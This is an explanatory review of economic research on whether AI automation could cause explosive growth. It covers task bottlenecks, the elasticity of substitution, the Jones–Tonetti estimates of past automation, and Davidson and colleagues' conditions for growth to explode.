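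But their calculation assumes that tastes don't change with income. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives an example that suggests they do. He notes that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington, DC, earned an average of $17.47 an hour. Their customers were rich enough to pay for human service. If people want more of such service as they get richer, today's share of spending on it is a poor guide to f, and growth would slow sooner than the formula implies.

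Davidson offers two reasons to doubt that this preference could hold back the whole world economy. First, a single group that did not share it could grow explosively and come to account for most of world output. Second, spending on everything automated could fall towards zero only if people gave up spending on weapons and control of resources, which rivals would be unlikely to do. If automated goods kept a constant share of spending, the economy would be in the Cobb–Douglas case, where output has no ceiling.

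### Doubts about the growth models

Hammond mainly objects to the method of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu, who rely on models in which machines replace labour entirely and output depends on capital raised to some power. Without further technical progress, growth fades if the power is slightly below 1 and rises to infinity if it is slightly above. Hammond calls explosive growth "a trivial consequence" of this knife-edge.

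The threshold is less strict once research responds to output. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates whenever the power is above 0.68, so it can accelerate even with considerable diminishing returns. Hammond replies that the estimated value would probably fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied. He adds that gains from scale in one industry need not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but eventually people want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza may not help with those. Neither side can settle this with data because no economy has had billions of artificial researchers.

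These criticisms mostly do not apply to the level effect, because it does not depend on increasing returns or feedback from research. Hammond expects AI to cause a temporary speed-up that "could be quite dramatic", but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu had cited China, which grew about 10 per cent a year for long periods. Hammond answers that China was catching up from a low base, and doubts that present institutions could survive much faster change. This disagreement is about how fast output would rise, which the formula for the level effect does not determine.

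### Living standards and measured growth

Coey considers the argument over total growth largely a distraction. He imagines an economy that makes only houses and code. If AI makes programmers ever more productive while builders' productivity stays the same, the share of spending on code falls towards zero and total growth falls with it, even while the output of code explodes. The growth rate alone would not show that people had become much richer.

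How much richer people get depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and housing. Suppose σ = 0.5 and spending is initially split evenly between the two. If programmers become 100 times as productive, people end up with 18 times as much code and 1.8 times as much housing. Measured at the original prices, total output rises tenfold. But statisticians usually update the prices as they change, which gives only a 3.3-fold rise. If programmers become 10,000 times as productive, output rises 100-fold at the original prices and 3.9-fold at updated prices.

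In this example, the smaller figures are the better guide to living standards, because extra code is worth less and less to people who are short of houses. Erdil and Besiroglu show that in a model of this kind, GDP with updated prices rises exactly in line with how well off people are. So growth can stall after living standards have risen a long way, but the GDP figures will already include that rise.

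Living standards could soar without much measured growth at any stage only if tastes changed with income or statisticians missed the value of new and better products. Coey acknowledges this in a footnote and expects AI to make the measurement problem worse. That problem has been small so far. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. But AI could bring far stranger products than free websites, and Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that theory alone is little help in predicting how GDP would respond.

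GDP may also be the wrong measure for some purposes. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively even if demand for human-made services limited GDP growth.

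## Whether automation can outpace the remaining bottlenecks

Whether output meets a ceiling, and how quickly it approaches one, depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. One 2026 model estimates how fast automation has progressed in the United States since 1950 and projects it forward. Another 2026 model calculates how fast automation would have to progress for growth to explode despite bottlenecks.

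### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the same kind of complementary tasks as the Aghion–Jones–Jones model, but both machines and people can get better at each task over time. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. This gives

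TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

Baseline growth comes from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources, such as higher quality. The gap is how much faster machines improve than people.

To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti use the fact that automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. When machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks, the effective productivity of labour rises by 1/(1 − σ) per cent, or 1.43 per cent if σ is 0.3. In American private business, effective labour productivity grew by 2.3 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, while machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Automation therefore contributed 2.4 points a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1. Since TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital earned 35 per cent of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster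 than people.

That is a lower bound if firms tend to automate the tasks with high labour costs first, as Jones and Tonetti assume. They also calculate that at least 87 per cent of TFP growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken on no new tasks.

The automation rate is the least reliable number here. No statistical agency records when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could do in principle, and estimate how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. The average estimate for private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

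If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 and the baseline rises to as much as 1.1 points, so automation would explain almost none of the growth in TFP. An error of that size seems quite possible, since the suggested tasks include managing a factory, and it is hard to say what fraction of that was automated in 1957.

### The evidence for a low elasticity

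Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite a review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, which puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3. They also cite newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat all these figures as upper bounds, because capital–labour elasticities include the effect of firms automating more tasks.

Their other evidence is what businesses pay for computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in private business fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. That fits a σ below 1 but doesn't show whether it is 0.3 or 0.8. If computing had become just ten times cheaper since 2000 and its uses had stayed the same, a σ of 0.3 would have cut relative spending on it by about four fifths, but it fell by less than a third. Either computers took on many new tasks, which is likely, or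 σ is well above 0.3.

The value matters a great deal for what AI could add. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. Making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by 2 per cent if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and by 0.9 per cent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work worth a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 18–19 per cent if σ is 0.3 and by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

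These gains are small partly because all other inputs stay where they are. If the office workers whose jobs disappeared could move freely into the remaining tasks, the gain would rise from 19 per cent to 78 per cent. The formula also holds technology fixed, although unlimited cognitive work would presumably include unlimited scientific research.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti include research again in their simulations. Output funds research, and research produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again.

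The model uses two sets of numbers. The first continues past trends and matches all private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The second matches the computer sector, where the gap is 9.5 points, and assumes that every machine improves the way computers have. Each version has three possible outcomes, depending on what happens to the last tasks.

| Tasks left to people in the end | Matched to private business | Matched to computers |
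|---|---|---|
| None, from a definite date | Growth explodes, but only after about 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
| 3% for good | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year |

In the version matched to private business, income per person is growing by only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. The three endings look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth figures which one was coming. In the computer version, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040.

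Those figures come from the March 2026 draft and are still being revised. In May, Charles Jones (2026) presented results from a newer run in slides for a talk called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The private-business version had hardly changed, but growth in the computer version now reached 13 per cent.

On the paper's figures, people did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023 and earned 58 per cent of income. If they ended up doing only 3 per cent of tasks, and machines could do unlimited amounts of the rest, income per person would be about 18 times its 2023 level, before counting any improvement in people themselves. Growth would average more than 30 per cent a year if that rise took less than eleven years. In these simulations, permanent bottleneck tasks rule out explosive growth because automation is slow as well as incomplete.

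Why is it so slow? Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ. When the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. It is roughly

Φ = (growth in people's productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth in total output

Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or just under 1, for private business and about 2 for computers. Their more exact value for private business is 0.95. With that value, growth of income per person settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If n is 1 per cent a year, this gives the 19 per cent in the table.

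This estimate of Φ is too close to the threshold to rely on heavily. If the automation rate is half what ChatGPT estimated, with the rest of the formula unchanged, Φ falls to 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 per cent a year. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ rises to 1.3 and growth eventually explodes. The long-run forecast for private business therefore depends on the automation rate and σ, neither of which is known to within a factor of two. The forecast of a slow start is more robust because it mostly reflects how slowly automation has gone so far, though AI might change that pace.

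### Objections to projecting the past

Dominic Coey thinks the model explains past growth well but will not persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves all machines at the same rate. In reality, bottleneck tasks become expensive, which gives inventors a strong reason to work on them. This incentive has existed for decades in health care and education, but neither has become cheap.

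Because the model has a single stock of ideas, AI research also cannot speed itself up separately from other research. Coey adds that AI might change parameters that the model holds fixed, such as how much harder discoveries get as knowledge accumulates. Coey also says that people and machines often do a task together. In the model, a better computer never makes a worker better at their own task. If people and machines did bottleneck tasks together, better machines would raise output in those tasks too.

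Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, as a kind of labour that grows through investment. This alone would change less than it seems to, because the model already has machines that grow this way. Digital workers would help with the bottlenecks only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, so the suggestion is a claim about how fast automation will go.

After hearing Charles Jones speak, the blogger Bayesian Investor predicted growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person to arrive around 2030. On this view, the historical data don't capture the change because they end between 2017 and 2023, and AI systems that transfer learning from one task to another have only recently become good enough to matter. Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops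 mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

The last step is slightly too strong, since σ still matters if machines improve at very different rates in different tasks. Bayesian Investor does expect limits such as energy to remain. The timing is also a guess, extrapolated from tests of cognitive work to physical work, where the evidence is thinner. But if the robots did arrive by 2030, the Jones–Tonetti model would also produce much faster growth, so the two sides disagree mainly about the automation rate.

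### How fast automation would have to be

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better chips and algorithms both increase the amount of AI labour, which helps to design the next chips and algorithms. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and more computers.

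Without bottlenecks, growth explodes if these loops together overcome the diminishing returns to research, meaning that each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson and colleagues calculate that this happens once AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. Automating 8 per cent would double long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in making final goods, because returns to chip research have diminished slowly. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

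These thresholds are low because they assume the Cobb–Douglas case. With σ below 1, as AI labour becomes abundant, its share of spending shrinks and the loops weaken. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but give a condition under which growth would still be explosive.

The condition comes from the same race between automation and accumulation that sets capital's share in the Aghion–Jones–Jones model. With σ in place of ρ, and β now the share of tasks that AI does, spending on AI labour relative to human labour is

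(β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) × (AI labour/human labour)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

For this not to fall, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks, (1 − β)/β, must fall at least (1 − σ) times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour. (The paper writes θ for σ.)

Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI labour per person doubles every year. The ratio of human tasks to AI tasks must then fall by 29 per cent a year. If AI does half of all tasks at the start, it must do 85 per cent after five years and about 97 per cent after ten. If σ is 0.3, the ratio must fall by 38 per cent a year, and AI must do more than 99 per cent of tasks after ten years.

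Faster progress in AI makes the condition harder to meet. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If AI labour grew at that pace, the ratio would have to fall by 45 per cent a year even at σ = 0.5.

Past automation was much slower than this. ChatGPT's estimates for Jones and Tonetti imply that the ratio of human to machine tasks in private business fell by about 3 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. If spending on AI and human labour started out equal, AI labour doubled every year, and the ratio of human to AI tasks fell at that historical rate, AI's share of the spending would drop from 50 to about 4 per cent in five years. The comparison is rough, because the historical figure covers every kind of machine and software spreads faster than tractors did.

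Davidson and colleagues show that bottlenecks alone don't rule out explosive growth, since a σ below 1 is compatible with it if automation is fast enough. They do not show that automation is likely to be that fast. They call their result "a statement about possibility" and list the pace of automation among the things that will decide the outcome. If automation were too slow, the feedback loops would weaken gradually rather than end growth at once, and output could still rise a long way in the meantime.

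### Bottlenecks in research

Much of the case for such rapid automation rests on AI doing research, but research also has bottleneck tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025), a co-author of the Aghion–Jones–Jones model, analyses them in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He considers a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between machines and people. How much AI speeds up the laboratory's work depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the tasks complement one another.

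In the short run, making AI 1 per cent better at the tasks it already does speeds up progress by 1 per cent multiplied by machines' share of research spending. If σ is 0.5 and AI does half the tasks at the same cost as people, that share is 50 per cent, so progress speeds up by half a per cent. If AI is 100 times as cost-effective as people at those tasks, the share is only 9 per cent, and the same improvement adds less than a tenth of a per cent. The table shows how much faster a partly automated laboratory would work than an all-human one, with σ at 0.5.

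| Share of research tasks AI does | AI 10 times as cost-effective | AI 100 times as cost-effective | AI unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 84 | 10,000 |

An AI that does half the tasks perfectly is less useful than one that does 90 per cent of them ten times as well as people. The larger estimates of the gain assume that a laboratory can spend its savings on hiring more people for the remaining tasks at the same wage. One laboratory might manage that, but if every laboratory tried, suitable researchers would soon become scarce.

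*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI research. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on the tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. More efficiency is like having more automated researchers, but greater numbers can't always make up for missing ability. The paper objects to a standard model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that, besides labour, AI research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and that slow growth in either could hold back software progress.

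*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI companies already report that AI speeds up their internal research. The speed-up could come from greater efficiency or greater capability, so it isn't enough to show how quickly the share of automated tasks is rising. The speed condition depends on that share.

In other sciences, AI may do one step very well and leave the rest almost unchanged. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, helps with an early step in designing a cancer drug. According to Benjamin Jones, researchers must also work out what the protein does, find a compound that disrupts the cancer with few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. Charles Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI agents may soon do some of that work,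 proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, which would leave more ideas to check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, treats validating those ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. A laboratory that can test only ten ideas a month gains little from a hundred more proposals, unless AI also helps it choose which to test or speeds up the tests.
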